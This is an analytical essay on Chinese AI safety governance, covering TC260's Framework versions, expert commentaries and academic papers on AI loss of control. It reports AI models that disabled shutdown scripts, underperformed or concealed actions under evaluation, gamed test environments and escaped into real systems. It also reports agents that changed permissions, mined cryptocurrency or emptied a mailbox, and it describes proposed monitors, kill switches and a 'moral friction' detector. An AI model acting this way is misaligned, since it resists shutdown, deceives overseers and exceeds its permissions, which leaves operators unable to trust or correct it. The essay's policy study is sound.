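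CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency response centre, led the work on version 2.0 of the framework, which came out in Kunming on 15 September 2025 (Jiang, *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*, China Daily, 2025). Two months later, Jiang quoted the new passage on runaway AI in a longer article, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025). The new passage closely follows the old one.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) |
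|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "there is a risk" | "it cannot be excluded" |
| What sets it off | fast development of AI | a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence |
| Outside resources | AI acquires them by itself | the same |
| Self-replication | yes | yes |
| Self-awareness | yes | yes |
| Seeking power | yes | yes |
| Outcome | AI attempts "to seize control from humans" | AI is "vying with humanity for control" |
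| General principle on loss of control | none | trustworthy application and preventing loss of control |

The two English versions have different translators, so the change from "seize" to "vying" may only reflect the translation. Apart from the leap, every element of the scenario was already in the 2024 version, so Chinese regulators had described runaway AI a year before 2.0.

The leap still matters to the argument because officials could watch for signs of a gradual danger and respond, but would need the means of control in place before a sudden one. That makes the sudden scenario a much better fit for bottom-line thinking.

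Between 1.0 and 2.0, TC260 changed the precautions more than the scenario. In 1.0, it offered two technical measures against all of its "ethical risks". Developers should screen training data and outputs for discrimination, and AI in government, critical infrastructure and similar fields should have efficient emergency controls. Neither measure would do much about a system that copies itself. In 2.0, TC260 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to the Carnegie Endowment analysis *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). In a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which begins with human control, it also asked that people keep the final decision at critical stages.

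The four principles in version 1.0 covered prudence, agile regulation, shared responsibility and international cooperation. The new version adds a fifth, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. This moves loss of control from the end of a list to the front of the document.

Version 2.0 also used "loss of control" in another sense. It warned of losing control over knowledge and capabilities concerning nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, because AI models learn from broad data and extremists could extract what they need. An AI system that followed a terrorist's instructions would still be controllable in the sense that it obeyed its operator, but control over the knowledge would be lost.

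Sheehan and Singer also concluded that 2.0 was meant mainly for a domestic audience. It came with an official English translation and promoted international cooperation, but the regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. This is some evidence that human control is more than diplomatic language, since 2.0 recommended it to Chinese developers and ministries ten months before Xi's speech in Shanghai.

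### From the formula to human survival

Specialists published commentaries on 2.0, and Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at Beijing Institute of Technology, explicitly linked 2.0 to the leaders' formula. According to Jiang, Hong explains the new principle in four steps.

1. The principle is intended to ensure that the evolution of AI remains "safe, reliable and controllable". Xi applied the three adjectives to AI. Hong applies them to its evolution, so they now cover systems that nobody has built yet.
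2. The principle must guard against "runaway risks". Hong here treats loss of control as the opposite of "controllable" and leaves out foreign chips, hackers and political content.
3. These risks could threaten human survival and development.
4. AI must stay firmly under human control. The 2023 Initiative contains the same demand, so Hong ends in official language, as he began.

Hong was blunter in his Chinese text. He wrote, in Sheehan and Singer's translation, that version 2.0 had brought "the existential risks that AI might bring" into policy considerations. His two examples were the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

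The third step matters most to the argument and has the least support. The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" doesn't specify how bad a failure would be. Hong can cite the Framework's scenario of AI competing with humanity for control, but to conclude that human survival is at stake, he must assume that losing that contest would put people in mortal danger. That may well be true, but he doesn't argue for it in the reported text. His examples also cover more than his principle does, because someone could build a catastrophic weapon with an obedient AI without losing control of the AI. Since Hong was explaining the principle's purpose, some of the wording may be the committee's rather than his.

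Hong is an established academic, and his text belongs to a semi-official genre. Sheehan and Singer class it among the expert explainers of the Framework, which they consider a useful but imperfect guide to future regulation. Hong uses the formula as a premise to link TC260's worry about runaway AI to the words of the leadership. He also connects it to the risk of human extinction or something close to it.

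Hong asks for very modest measures. In Jiang's account, he praises labels and tracing for AI-generated content, and tools to detect deepfakes in government information and court evidence. Hong says these measures show China's openness to cooperation. He doesn't propose licences or a pause, and the measures he praises would not stop an AI system that resisted its operators.

Sheehan and Singer quoted the text approvingly in October 2025, and China Daily, a state newspaper, retold it to foreign readers in November. So the strong reading was acceptable, at least from this author and in this setting. It is impossible to say whether the formula helped, because a professor explaining a document that the regulator had just issued would be fairly safe without it.

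Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, explained "bottom line" much as Hong had explained "controllable". In a commentary on the CAC's website, he wrote that the bottom line the Framework is meant to protect includes humanity's long-term survival, alongside national security and social stability. Authors who want to link human survival to the Party's "bottom line" can now cite the regulator's website. He also thought the new section on wider social risks went beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation". He called the shift from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance, which slightly overstates the change, since much of the scenario dates from 2024.

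### Xi's words in the 2026 version

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of that year's cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on Xinhua's website. Xi had spoken in Shanghai in July, and the drafters rewrote the principle on loss of control in his words. In that principle, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) repeats almost all of his list, including the solid safety bottom line, and ends with the same ten characters on human control.

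Before the list, the drafters also named 智能体行为失控, loss of control over the behaviour of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), as a prominent risk to prevent. Xi had used *shikong* two months earlier without saying who might lose control of what, and TC260 now applied it to the behaviour of AI agents.

Preventing loss of control became a principle of the Framework in September 2025. Xi called for measures to forestall loss of control in July 2026, and TC260 adopted his sentence that September. Howard Wang reconstructed a similar path for "world-class military", with specialists using similar wording before the leader did. But timing alone can't show that Xi's speechwriters took anything from the Framework, and TC260 had itself presented the Framework's first version as a way to implement Xi's 2023 Initiative.

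The most useful passage for anyone trying to pin down "controllable" comes later, among the risks inherent in AI models. TC260 now writes that a model pursuing a task may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models that had received an instruction to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
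- Some models noticed that they were under evaluation and performed worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done, to get a better result.
- Some models exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real outside systems.

The drafters write that such behaviour challenges AI's 操作可控性 ("operational controllability") and 可中断性 ("interruptibility"). Here an official text finally uses "controllable" to refer to whether operators can direct a system and stop it. In 2024 the acquisition of outside resources was treated as a speculative future possibility, along with self-awareness, but in 2026 a version of it is listed among the defects of existing models, with reported cases.

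TC260 says in the preface that AI models already show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps a model make the next. It calls for attention and vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control. The opening principles also call for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic AI risks, and they add threats to human survival and development to the list of dangers that require timely action. The corresponding list in 1.0 covered only threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights.

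Version 3.0 nevertheless describes promoting innovation as the first priority (第一要务). It also still uses *shikong* loosely, for a single robot in a warehouse or a fleet that goes wrong and sets off a chain of accidents. It applies "controllable" to regulatory sandboxes too, which are supervised trials in which companies may make mistakes without the usual consequences. And it counts both a model's refusal to obey and a disruption of chip supplies through foreign export controls as inherent safety risks of AI.

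That breadth is the main objection to reading the Framework as a document about runaway machines. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews, argues that Americans fear technology escaping from humans, while China's government fears technology escaping the order of state and society. It notes that the appendix on trustworthy AI in 3.0 includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Sheehan and Singer similarly observed of 2.0 that an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. The commentary's contrast is too neat, since 3.0 also warns about disabled shutdown scripts for reasons that any engineer would recognise. But the Party has its own motive for wanting AI under control, and an essayist who writes about human survival can appeal to that motive.

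### A source to cite

Before September 2025, an essayist who claimed that "controllable" extends to human survival was giving a personal interpretation of Xi. After that, the essayist could cite others for it. The Framework describes the loss-of-control scenario, Hong connects it to the formula, and Wang Yingchun connects it to the bottom line. An editor who objects has to argue against a document that the internet regulator guided and experts whom state media quoted.

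Newspapers credit the framework to a higher authority than the regulator does. The regulator's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls version 2.0 a "technical document" of a standards committee. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, credited it to "the Chinese government". An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) did the same for version 3.0. A writer who relies on these reports to say that the Chinese government has warned of AI vying with humanity for control is repeating the state press's attribution.

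The day after version 3.0 of the Framework appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman mentioned the Framework and used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" in the same reply, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

Still, the formula and the Framework don't have to lead to the strong reading. In both versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the Framework, TC260 describes the AI it wants to foster as safe, reliable, fair and transparent. It leaves out "controllable" in the sentence where one would most expect the leaders' full formula. Experts and journalists often add the formula afterwards, and may mean very little by it.

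*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) is a report on 央广网, the website of China National Radio. In it, Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the Cyberspace Administration of China, says the country still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a mix of self-assessment by companies, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Near the end, unnamed experts say China wants AI to develop in a safe, reliable and controllable direction. Nobody in the report mentions a model that refuses to shut down, although the framework it covers has a box on the subject.

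The Framework therefore makes it fairly clear that Chinese authors can discuss AI escaping human control, because TC260 has done so three times. It gives those authors less protection. Howard Wang advised treating the formulations of lower bodies with caution until a higher authority endorses them. In his Shanghai speech, Xi endorsed the term *shikong* and the goal of human control, but he did not mention self-replication or self-aware machines. An author who quotes the Framework's passages on those two subjects has the backing only of a standards committee.

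The Framework isn't binding, unlike the regulation that the villagers of Sheqi county had. An essayist can quote the Framework to show that experts consider a danger real, but can't accuse a company of breaking it.

### Advice, yardsticks and rules

Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that the Framework isn't mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick (标尺) for supervising companies. He added that companies that follow it can earn customers' trust. The interview is reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). If regulators do use the Framework this way, it could affect companies' behaviour a good deal, but Wen gave no example of their having done so.

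The record up to late 2025 was less encouraging for anyone worried about loss of control. Sheehan and Singer found that China's binding AI rules had been driven mainly by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and employment as secondary concerns. They did expect the Framework to turn into binding standards much faster than similar American guidance would, and version 1.0 had set a precedent. Four months after its release, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these were in force by October 2025. But the ones that Sheehan and Singer mention cover the labelling of AI-generated content, the area closest to the existing rules on information.

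Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Loss of control could enter binding rules through such a standard, because a very capable system in a sensitive field would presumably get a high grade. Geopolitechs was more sceptical that regulation was heading that way, because the CAC had not hurried to issue new binding law after its rules on generative AI, and much of the academic debate on AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policy. On this view, the CAC uses the annual Framework to stay influential without legislating.

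In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy that brought loss of control closer to day-to-day regulation, but in a much narrower sense. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) gives the policy's title as 智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见, roughly "Implementation Opinions on the Regulated Application and Innovative Development of Agents". Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, reports that the policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents.

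Developers must get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, intervening in it, blocking it and recovering from it. They must also protect agents against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and security flaws. Users should know what an agent has decided by itself and keep the final decision.

HK01's reporter gives examples of what this covers: an agent that changed system permissions in the middle of the night, one that secretly mined cryptocurrency on its owners' servers, and one that emptied the personal mailbox of a person in charge of safety. Each operator lost control of the agent for a while, but none of the agents was competing with humanity for control. The sensible remedies are logs, limited permissions and a way to undo the damage. TC260 took the same approach in 3.0 with an appendix on agents. According to OhmyNews, TC260 asks companies to give each agent its own identity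 and as few permissions as possible, have a person approve risky operations, and cancel an agent's credentials when the agent is taken out of service. The commentator compares this to managing staff.

The May policy has more administrative weight than the Framework but supports a narrower claim. Three powerful agencies back it, and Outlook India describes its provisions as requirements, but "opinions" (意见) usually set a direction for officials and companies and rarely attach penalties themselves. An author could cite the policy to argue that every agent needs a working off switch, but would have to cite the Framework or Hong to argue that AI threatens human survival.

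The gap between the two meanings may be closing. China has begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told reporters it would be the first of its kind in the world. Regulators also now discuss incidents that fit both meanings. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reported that on 1 September 2026 the CAC official Wang Lihong cited frontier models that had broken out of tests and into real systems. An engineer can treat such a break-out as a failure of permissions and isolation, while an essayist can treat it as an early sign of the contest for control that TC260 described in 2024.

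## Academic writing from a Party School paper on an AI "Chernobyl" to a report on superintelligence

Three months before TC260 published version 2.0 of its Framework, Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, proposed that developers build into AI the rule 失控即自毁, meaning that a system which escapes control destroys itself. The paper, *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, starts from bottom-line thinking and arrives at this rule and many other measures.

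Weng Chunlu studies national security policy at the school, which trains Party officials, and a state grant for research on national security law funded his work. Someone in that position would probably handle official phrases with care, so his paper is a good test of how far "bottom-line thinking" can support an argument about AI.

### How bottom-line thinking leads to an AI "Chernobyl"

The argument has six steps.

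1. Modernisation produces forces that obstruct it. Weng takes this idea, "reflexivity" (自反性), from modern theories of risk such as that of the sociologist Anthony Giddens, and treats the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a painful confirmation. AI is another landmark of modernisation, so it could bring a disaster of the same kind.
2. Existing research misses this disaster, because scholars treat AI as an ordinary social problem and have not reasoned from bottom-line thinking.
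3. The danger comes either as a sudden crisis that nobody foresaw (a "black swan") or as a visible threat that people allow to grow (a "grey rhino").
4. Both have the same technical causes. People and AI systems cannot follow each other's reasoning, and AI acts too fast for anyone to correct it. A self-driving car that recognises a pedestrian, calculates a path and brakes within a tenth of a second leaves its passenger no moment to step in. A small error can then set off a chain of others.
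5. Ordinary risk management looks at how a danger develops and what harm it does. Weng adds the agent that causes the danger at the start and the after-effects of the harm at the end, which gives him the four stages of his title.
6. Planners must prepare for the worst case. He defines this as AI breaking out of human control and causing a collapse of society's values, its science and technology, and its social order.

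Weng's argument is weak just before its last step. His examples up to that point are misread road signs, wrong diagnoses, market crashes and a military drone that picks the wrong target, and none of them involves an AI system resisting its operators. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that AI could pass a critical threshold and then improve itself faster than people can control it, but only in his literature review, and he doesn't defend it.

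Bottom-line thinking fills this gap, because an author who plans for the worst case doesn't have to show that it is likely. Weng goes further and tells planners to treat extreme scenarios as certain to happen. A planner who gives a catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance would ordinarily divide its cost by a thousand before comparing it with the cost of prevention. Under Weng's instruction the planner skips that division, and almost any precaution looks worthwhile. But the same instruction would apply to pandemics, earthquakes and wars, so it doesn't help planners divide a budget among them.

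A specialist in Party language could fairly object that people can prepare for the worst without assuming it will happen. That objection concerns the degree of caution and would not show that Weng had applied the doctrine to the wrong subject.

He uses his metaphor with more restraint, presenting Chernobyl as a failure of technology and of modernity in general. He does not mention that Soviet officials at first concealed the accident, although transparency is his first safety principle. He applies that principle to algorithms, user interfaces and data, but not to governments.

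### What the three baselines require

Weng calls his principles "baselines" (基准).

Weng proposes the transparency baseline because blame is hard to assign. If a medical AI recommends the wrong treatment, the fault may lie with the data supplier, the engineers or the hospital, and blaming any of them does not undo the harm. Weng wants independent auditors to trace a system's decisions with standard tools, without access to its secret source code. The system should show users what it is about to do and why, and let them report mistakes. Developers should also be able to trace each piece of data from collection to deletion.

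Loss of control falls under the prevention baseline. This baseline begins with a safety threshold, which Weng defines as the point beyond which people can no longer control a particular system's risks. A fixed threshold would either hold the technology back needlessly or stop protecting people once conditions changed. He therefore proposes a "breathing" boundary that developers keep adjusting based on the system's internal state, its surroundings and past incidents. They would have to justify each adjustment to outside reviewers, and users would see the safety level in real time.

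For the worst case, he asks for much more:

- Monitors scan the system's underlying decision logic continuously, as well as its outputs.
- Developers build an ethics module into the core of the algorithm that the system cannot bypass.
- Critical systems have a physical cut-off, separate from the algorithm, that works like a circuit breaker.
- Models that can write code by themselves count as high-risk and undergo a monthly "cognitive audit". For robots, the authorities collect a deposit proportional to the most damage the machine could do.
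- When any region detects an extreme risk, it can freeze particular functions of similar systems all over the world until a safety assessment is complete.
- Developers remain liable for extreme risks for the rest of their lives.

He also wants backups for less dramatic failures. A city that runs on the newest algorithms would keep a basic offline version to supply water and electricity. Developers would have to offer at least three technically different safeguards for the same point of failure.

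The remaining baseline, "interruption", means stopping harm from passing from one generation to the next through energy use, the misuse of personal data and the disappearance of human work. It doesn't cover the off switch, which Weng places under prevention. His remedies include a progressive energy tax, a fee that developers pay towards the ethical damage of an earlier system before they launch a new one, and a retraining fund financed by the companies that replace workers.

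The physical cut-off is the most convincing of the measures against runaway AI because it doesn't depend on the system's cooperation. The self-destruct rule is weaker. Weng expects it to make AI restrain itself before it crosses the boundary, but such deterrence works only on a system that foresees its own destruction and would rather avoid it, and that system also has a reason to disable the mechanism. TC260 reported in version 3.0 of its Framework that some models had already tampered with shutdown scripts. The worldwide freeze would need an authority that both American and Chinese companies obeyed, and Weng doesn't name one.

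These demands would cost companies a great deal. Hong Yanqing, who drew the link to human survival a few months later, praised content labels and detection tools, while Weng asks for audits, deposits, taxes and lifelong liability. Weng adds the usual reassurance that he wants to draw a line for development, not restrict it. In his conclusion, he suggests that society might keep some people in key fields entirely apart from AI, so that it can never learn how they think and they can serve as humanity's last "weapon" against it. He takes the idea from the "Wallfacers" in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels and admits that it has the flavour of science fiction.

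The authorities Weng quotes are Giddens and Marx, not Xi. He doesn't use the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", and the word "controllable" appears mainly in 常态可控 ("controllable under normal conditions"), his term for routine safeguards. He uses bottom-line thinking as his method without saying which leader made it important.

### An objection to nuclear comparisons

In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su and Jia (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue against comparing AI with nuclear technology. They were very unlikely to be responding to Weng, since both articles came out around the middle of 2025. They criticize better-known figures who drew the comparison. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted governments to limit access to frontier AI as they do with nuclear technology. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison looked to nuclear arms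 control for ways to stop an AI arms race, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in 2023 for an agency modelled on the one for atomic energy.

Su and Jia give three reasons why the comparison fails:

- Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a limited range of uses. AI depends on open-source work and becomes valuable by spreading, so it is closer to solar power.
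- A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is, but not always where it is. With AI, neither the regulator nor anyone else can say in advance what will go wrong. Su and Jia call this "common ignorance" (共同无知).
- Nuclear risk suits a central authority with strict powers. The rules for AI are already a patchwork, and they see little reason to expect the Chinese, American, British and European versions to converge.

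They also think the comparison is harmful because it turns AI into a security matter too quickly, which discourages open-source development. It also draws money and attention away from whatever the next important technology may be, and encourages people to see China and the United States as new Cold War rivals, although the Cold War blocs had almost no economic ties with each other.

Much of this would count against Weng's worldwide freeze, which resembles the centralised control that Su and Jia reject. It counts less against the rest of his paper, because his analogy is to a reactor accident and they mostly have weapons and non-proliferation in mind. Their idea of common ignorance partly hurts his case and partly helps it. If nobody knows what will go wrong, nobody knows what a safety threshold should measure, but that ignorance is also a good reason to plan for the worst. To illustrate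 what the spread of frontier AI could do, Su and Jia mention fake news and the manipulation of public opinion. A reader worried that AI might escape human control would say that they have answered a different concern.

The disagreement shows that Chinese scholars have no single line to follow on how dangerous AI is or what it resembles. Su and Jia criticize the nuclear comparison only as a mistake in reasoning, whereas Zhang Zhiming suggested that the student he corrected at the Party School had departed from the Party's position.

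### An author who quotes Xi throughout

Yang Xiujun's 2024 article *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略* ("The formation, core meaning and practice of Xi Jinping's important statements on AI") arranges Xi's remarks into four "views", on strategic opportunity, technological empowerment, ethical norms and people's livelihood. Yang is a professor in the School of Marxism at Shanghai University and published the article in the journal *Marxism Studies*. Seven of its footnotes cite the *People's Daily* report of the 2018 study session.

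Yang Xiujun quotes the sentence on "safe, reliable and controllable" AI under ethical norms, in full and with correct punctuation, and explains it mainly with other quotations. Yang writes that making AI safe, reliable and controllable requires attention to the problems that arise in its development, and that Xi had therefore called for research on its legal, ethical and social aspects. Yang takes this as a sign of Xi's foresight. The article does not define "controllable".

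Its meaning becomes clearer when Yang Xiujun turns to practice. Yang warns that capital, platforms and hostile forces may manipulate AI, that people may lose their privacy, and that recommendation algorithms may spread historical nihilism (the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own), neoliberalism and populism. These dangers do not include an AI system escaping its operators. Yang describes AI as a tool and says that people cause the risks in the great majority of cases. The first remedy is for the Party to hold the leadership, the initiative and the command in AI development.

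This is also an interpretation, since Xi does not mention historical nihilism in the published summary of the 2018 session. Yang Xiujun extends Xi's phrase to political supervision, much as Weng extends bottom-line thinking to runaway machines. Unlike Weng's reading, Yang's would draw few objections from editors because it gives the Party a larger role.

Yang Xiujun quotes Xi at length but leaves out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had already announced by 2024. The initiative's demand for human control is the sentence that matters most to anyone worried about loss of control.

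### A term without a definition

Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Tsinghua CISS glossary entry that reported no definition of loss of control for AI in Chinese literature. He doesn't describe how he searched. Other Chinese texts certainly use the term as a category of danger, but using it that way doesn't establish which events count as loss of control.

Li proposes his own definition, under which AI is out of control if it cannot operate according to the goals people expect, or if people cannot effectively supervise its operation and intervene in it. This definition is very broad because either condition is enough. A translation program that keeps confusing two words meets the first condition, even though anyone can close it.

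He then suggests borrowing two legal tests for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions, as well as funding or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular act. Li thinks both tests could apply to AI, with an AI system in place of the armed group.

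The tests for overall control and effective control can give conflicting results. Suppose a company trains an agent, gives it tools and plans its work, and the agent then breaks into another firm's computers without being told to. The company has overall control of the agent but not effective control of the break-in, so a lawyer could say that it had control or that it did not. The tests also help a court decide whether a state is responsible for an act, but they don't help an engineer work out whether anybody can stop the system, which is what worries most people.

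The papers in this section use the term just as loosely. Weng puts two worries under the heading "loss of control of technology": Bostrom's self-improving AI, and a legal scholar's fear that ChatGPT and other foreign systems will carry hostile ideology into China.

Writers can use an undefined term more freely because there is no standard to correct them against. When Zhang Zhiming corrected the student, he could supply the official sentence. An editor who dislikes an essay on AI loss of control has no such sentence to cite, and would have to argue that the danger is unreal or the subject unsuitable.

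The same vagueness also leaves the writer less secure. If a reader takes "loss of control" as a hint about the Party's grip on society, the writer cannot point to an official definition that limits the phrase to machines. TC260's September 2026 list of examples helps, because a writer can now cite it.

### A superintelligence with a vote

The boldest of these texts is *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in an age of superintelligence") by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), which came out in July 2026 under the name of Fudan University in Shanghai. They wrote it for a forum at that year's World AI Conference, where Xi called AI "a trusted tool for humanity" and asked that it stay under human control.

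Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues add that it would have first-person experience, know how to preserve itself and act on its own account. They think current approaches to risk fail because people assume that AI develops continuously, that its dangers can be sorted into levels, and that it is a tool. In their view, the idea that AI is a tool is popular but short-sighted and somewhat harmful, because it hides the risks of AI that has become more than a tool.

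This paper says surprisingly little about loss of control, listing it with misuse among the risks that come from thinking of AI as a tool. Its subject is "spherical risk" (球状风险), a term based on the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea that people live inside shared spaces that form them, such as a couple or a nation. The paper argues that AI creates new spaces of this kind and changes the people inside them. Its example is an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and later took his own life, after which his father sued the company. The paper argues that an artificial relationship had replaced a human one and that the chatbot could not bear the responsibility a partner would, so it does not treat his death simply as a technical fault or the user's psychological problem.

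They propose a contract between people and AI. They draw on Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people gave up natural rights to escape a war of all against all, and on Faust, who traded his soul for power. They warn that people are making a similar trade by exchanging independent judgement for efficiency. The contract would let people revise the terms.

For the nearer future, they describe a fairly conventional safeguard in unusual language. A monitoring program watches an AI system's conversations for "moral friction". It compares the system with a reference model, and for each word it calculates:

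friction = loss of the current model − loss of the reference model

The "loss" is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave the word, so an unlikely word has a high loss. The program adds up the differences, and if the total passes a threshold, the system has to stop. A second program then examines the conflict. It can label an action "both" required and forbidden, as when someone must break down a door to save a life but must also respect property. It then tries to prove that the two rules serve the same higher goal. If it fails, a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public decides, and its ruling becomes a new rule for the system.

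Surprise is a poor measure of moral difficulty. A harmless message in a rare dialect may surprise the current model, while a familiar kind of cruelty may not. The threshold is also so sensitive that one word could be enough to stop the system. The sample code in the report sets it at a difference in loss of 0.5, and the difference is about 0.69 if the reference model gives a word a probability of 20 per cent and the current model gives it 10 per cent. The 0.5 is presumably a placeholder, but Yang Qingfeng and colleagues report no trial that would suggest a better number. They nevertheless aim to catch at least 90 per cent of conflicts and to extend the scheme worldwide within three years.

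Up to this point in the report, people have the final say, as Xi and TC260 require, but they lose it in the chapter on the more distant future. Humanity then consists of people whose thinking AI has reshaped, guardians who hold the keys to the contract, and people who live in reserves without AI enhancement. They all revise the contract together with the superintelligence, whose vote counts the same as that of a single reserve resident. An "ethicist AI" looks for contradictions in the contract and summons the parties, including the superintelligence, to renegotiate it. The report concludes that the future of human-machine relations is not a matter of who controls whom.

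The equal votes are strategic. If people had more votes than the superintelligence, the contract would be a command. Commands depend on force, and people would be much weaker, so the superintelligence would have no reason to obey. But a superintelligence powerful enough to ignore an unequal contract could also ignore an equal one, unless it already cares about fairness or gains something from cooperation. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the superintelligence might reinterpret every line of the contract. They also don't explain how the human committee's final rulings fit with the later equal votes.

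### What the Fudan report takes from official language

Yang Qingfeng and colleagues neither quote Xi nor use his formula. The closest they come is a list of principles for self-driving cars that places safety, reliability and controllability side by side, without reference to any leader. They cite the 2023 Initiative in a footnote and the bibliography as an example of a government initiative that warned of AI risks. In an appendix on AI rules around the world, they include "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信) AI among the aims of China's 2026 measures on ethics review.

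Those measures matter more in the conclusion, where the team says that it became urgent to put ethics into practice after ten ministries issued them. So the project's official support comes from a ministerial rule. The official language that the team does adopt is about development. The team says that its approach to AI ethics ultimately serves the national goal of building a country strong in science and technology (科技强国), and it sorts ethical issues by whether they hinder, fit in with or promote innovation.

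Several of their claims go well beyond the leaders' published statements:

- Leaders call AI a tool or a technology. The team treats a superintelligence as a new subject and a party to a contract.
- The Initiative and Xi's Shanghai speech both require that AI always remain under human control. The team gives a superintelligence an equal vote.
- Xi asked for laws, monitoring and emergency response. The team adds that ordinary citizens should be able to protest against AI systems, lawfully and in an organised way, and help to renegotiate the rules.

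The last claim may be the most sensitive in China, because it concerns people who exist now. The team directs it at technology oligarchs and warns that superintelligence controlled by transnational technology giants is becoming a new Leviathan. The team doesn't discuss whether citizens might also protest against an algorithm that a government agency uses.

The team takes its Chinese precedent from a story by the philosopher Han Fei, written more than two thousand years ago. The physician Bian Que warns a ruler that he has a slight illness, but the ruler ignores him until the disease reaches his bones and nobody can cure it. The team turns the four stages of the illness into four stages of AI risk, with ethical guidance for the mildest and law for the worst. The analogy is a little careless, since the last stage in the story is untreatable. But the moral, that people should act while a danger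 is small, is close to one part of bottom-line thinking, and quoting Han Fei carries no risk of misrepresenting Xi.

### People who align themselves with AI

Like the Fudan team, Sun and Wang Jue (2026), two scholars at Southeast University in Nanjing, question control as an aim. Their article, *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, appeared in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* in May 2026. They start from value alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values. They think this process can run backwards, so that people end up adopting the values of AI.

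Sun and Wang Jue describe three stages, none of which requires AI to intend the outcome. At first, AI only appears to share human values, and people trust it because they cannot see how it decides. They then come to depend on it, phrase their questions in the way it handles best and start to think along the same lines. Finally, society favours whatever a machine can calculate and neglects the rest. Sun and Wang Jue compare this to Hegel's account of a master who comes to depend on his servant.

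This counts as loss of control if control is defined broadly, to include people judging AI by standards they have not learned from it. It doesn't meet the strict definition, because people might still be able to correct or stop the system but would no longer want to. The three stages rest more on philosophical argument than on evidence that people's values have changed, and Sun and Wang Jue admit that the reversal is still hard to see.

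They recommend that people treat AI as a second subject, and suggest that the ultimate aim of AI ethics may not be control. But the equality exists only as an idea, since they call current AI a "quasi-subject" and propose strict limits on it. A regulator who wanted obedient machines could accept nearly all of their proposals. They would limit each model's lifespan, abilities, use of data and computing power, and influence on society. A built-in decay function would gradually weaken a model until it stopped working.

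Sun lectures and also works in the student affairs department of the university's Party committee, and one of the paper's two grants is for a project named after Xi's thought on culture. Neither fact is reflected in the argument, and Xi's name appears only in the funding note. The article cites the 2025 Government Work Report, the premier's annual address to the legislature, only to note that it mentioned AI in robots for the first time.

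### Why these authors could publish

Academics can write about AI beyond human control without quoting Xi, as Weng, Sun and Wang Jue, and the Fudan team all did. Yang Xiujun quotes him constantly but doesn't raise the subject. The journal received Weng's paper on 9 April 2025 and the revised version on 29 May. The Politburo's second study session on AI, on 25 April, gave Weng a new and very suitable quotation from Xi and more than a month to add it. The editors could also have suggested it, but the published paper doesn't include it.

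So academics can publish on this subject without quoting Xi. It is unclear whether quoting him would have made them any safer, because nobody knows which manuscripts editors rejected or which sentences authors removed beforehand. Weng's use of "bottom-line thinking" may also have reassured an editor who recognised the term.

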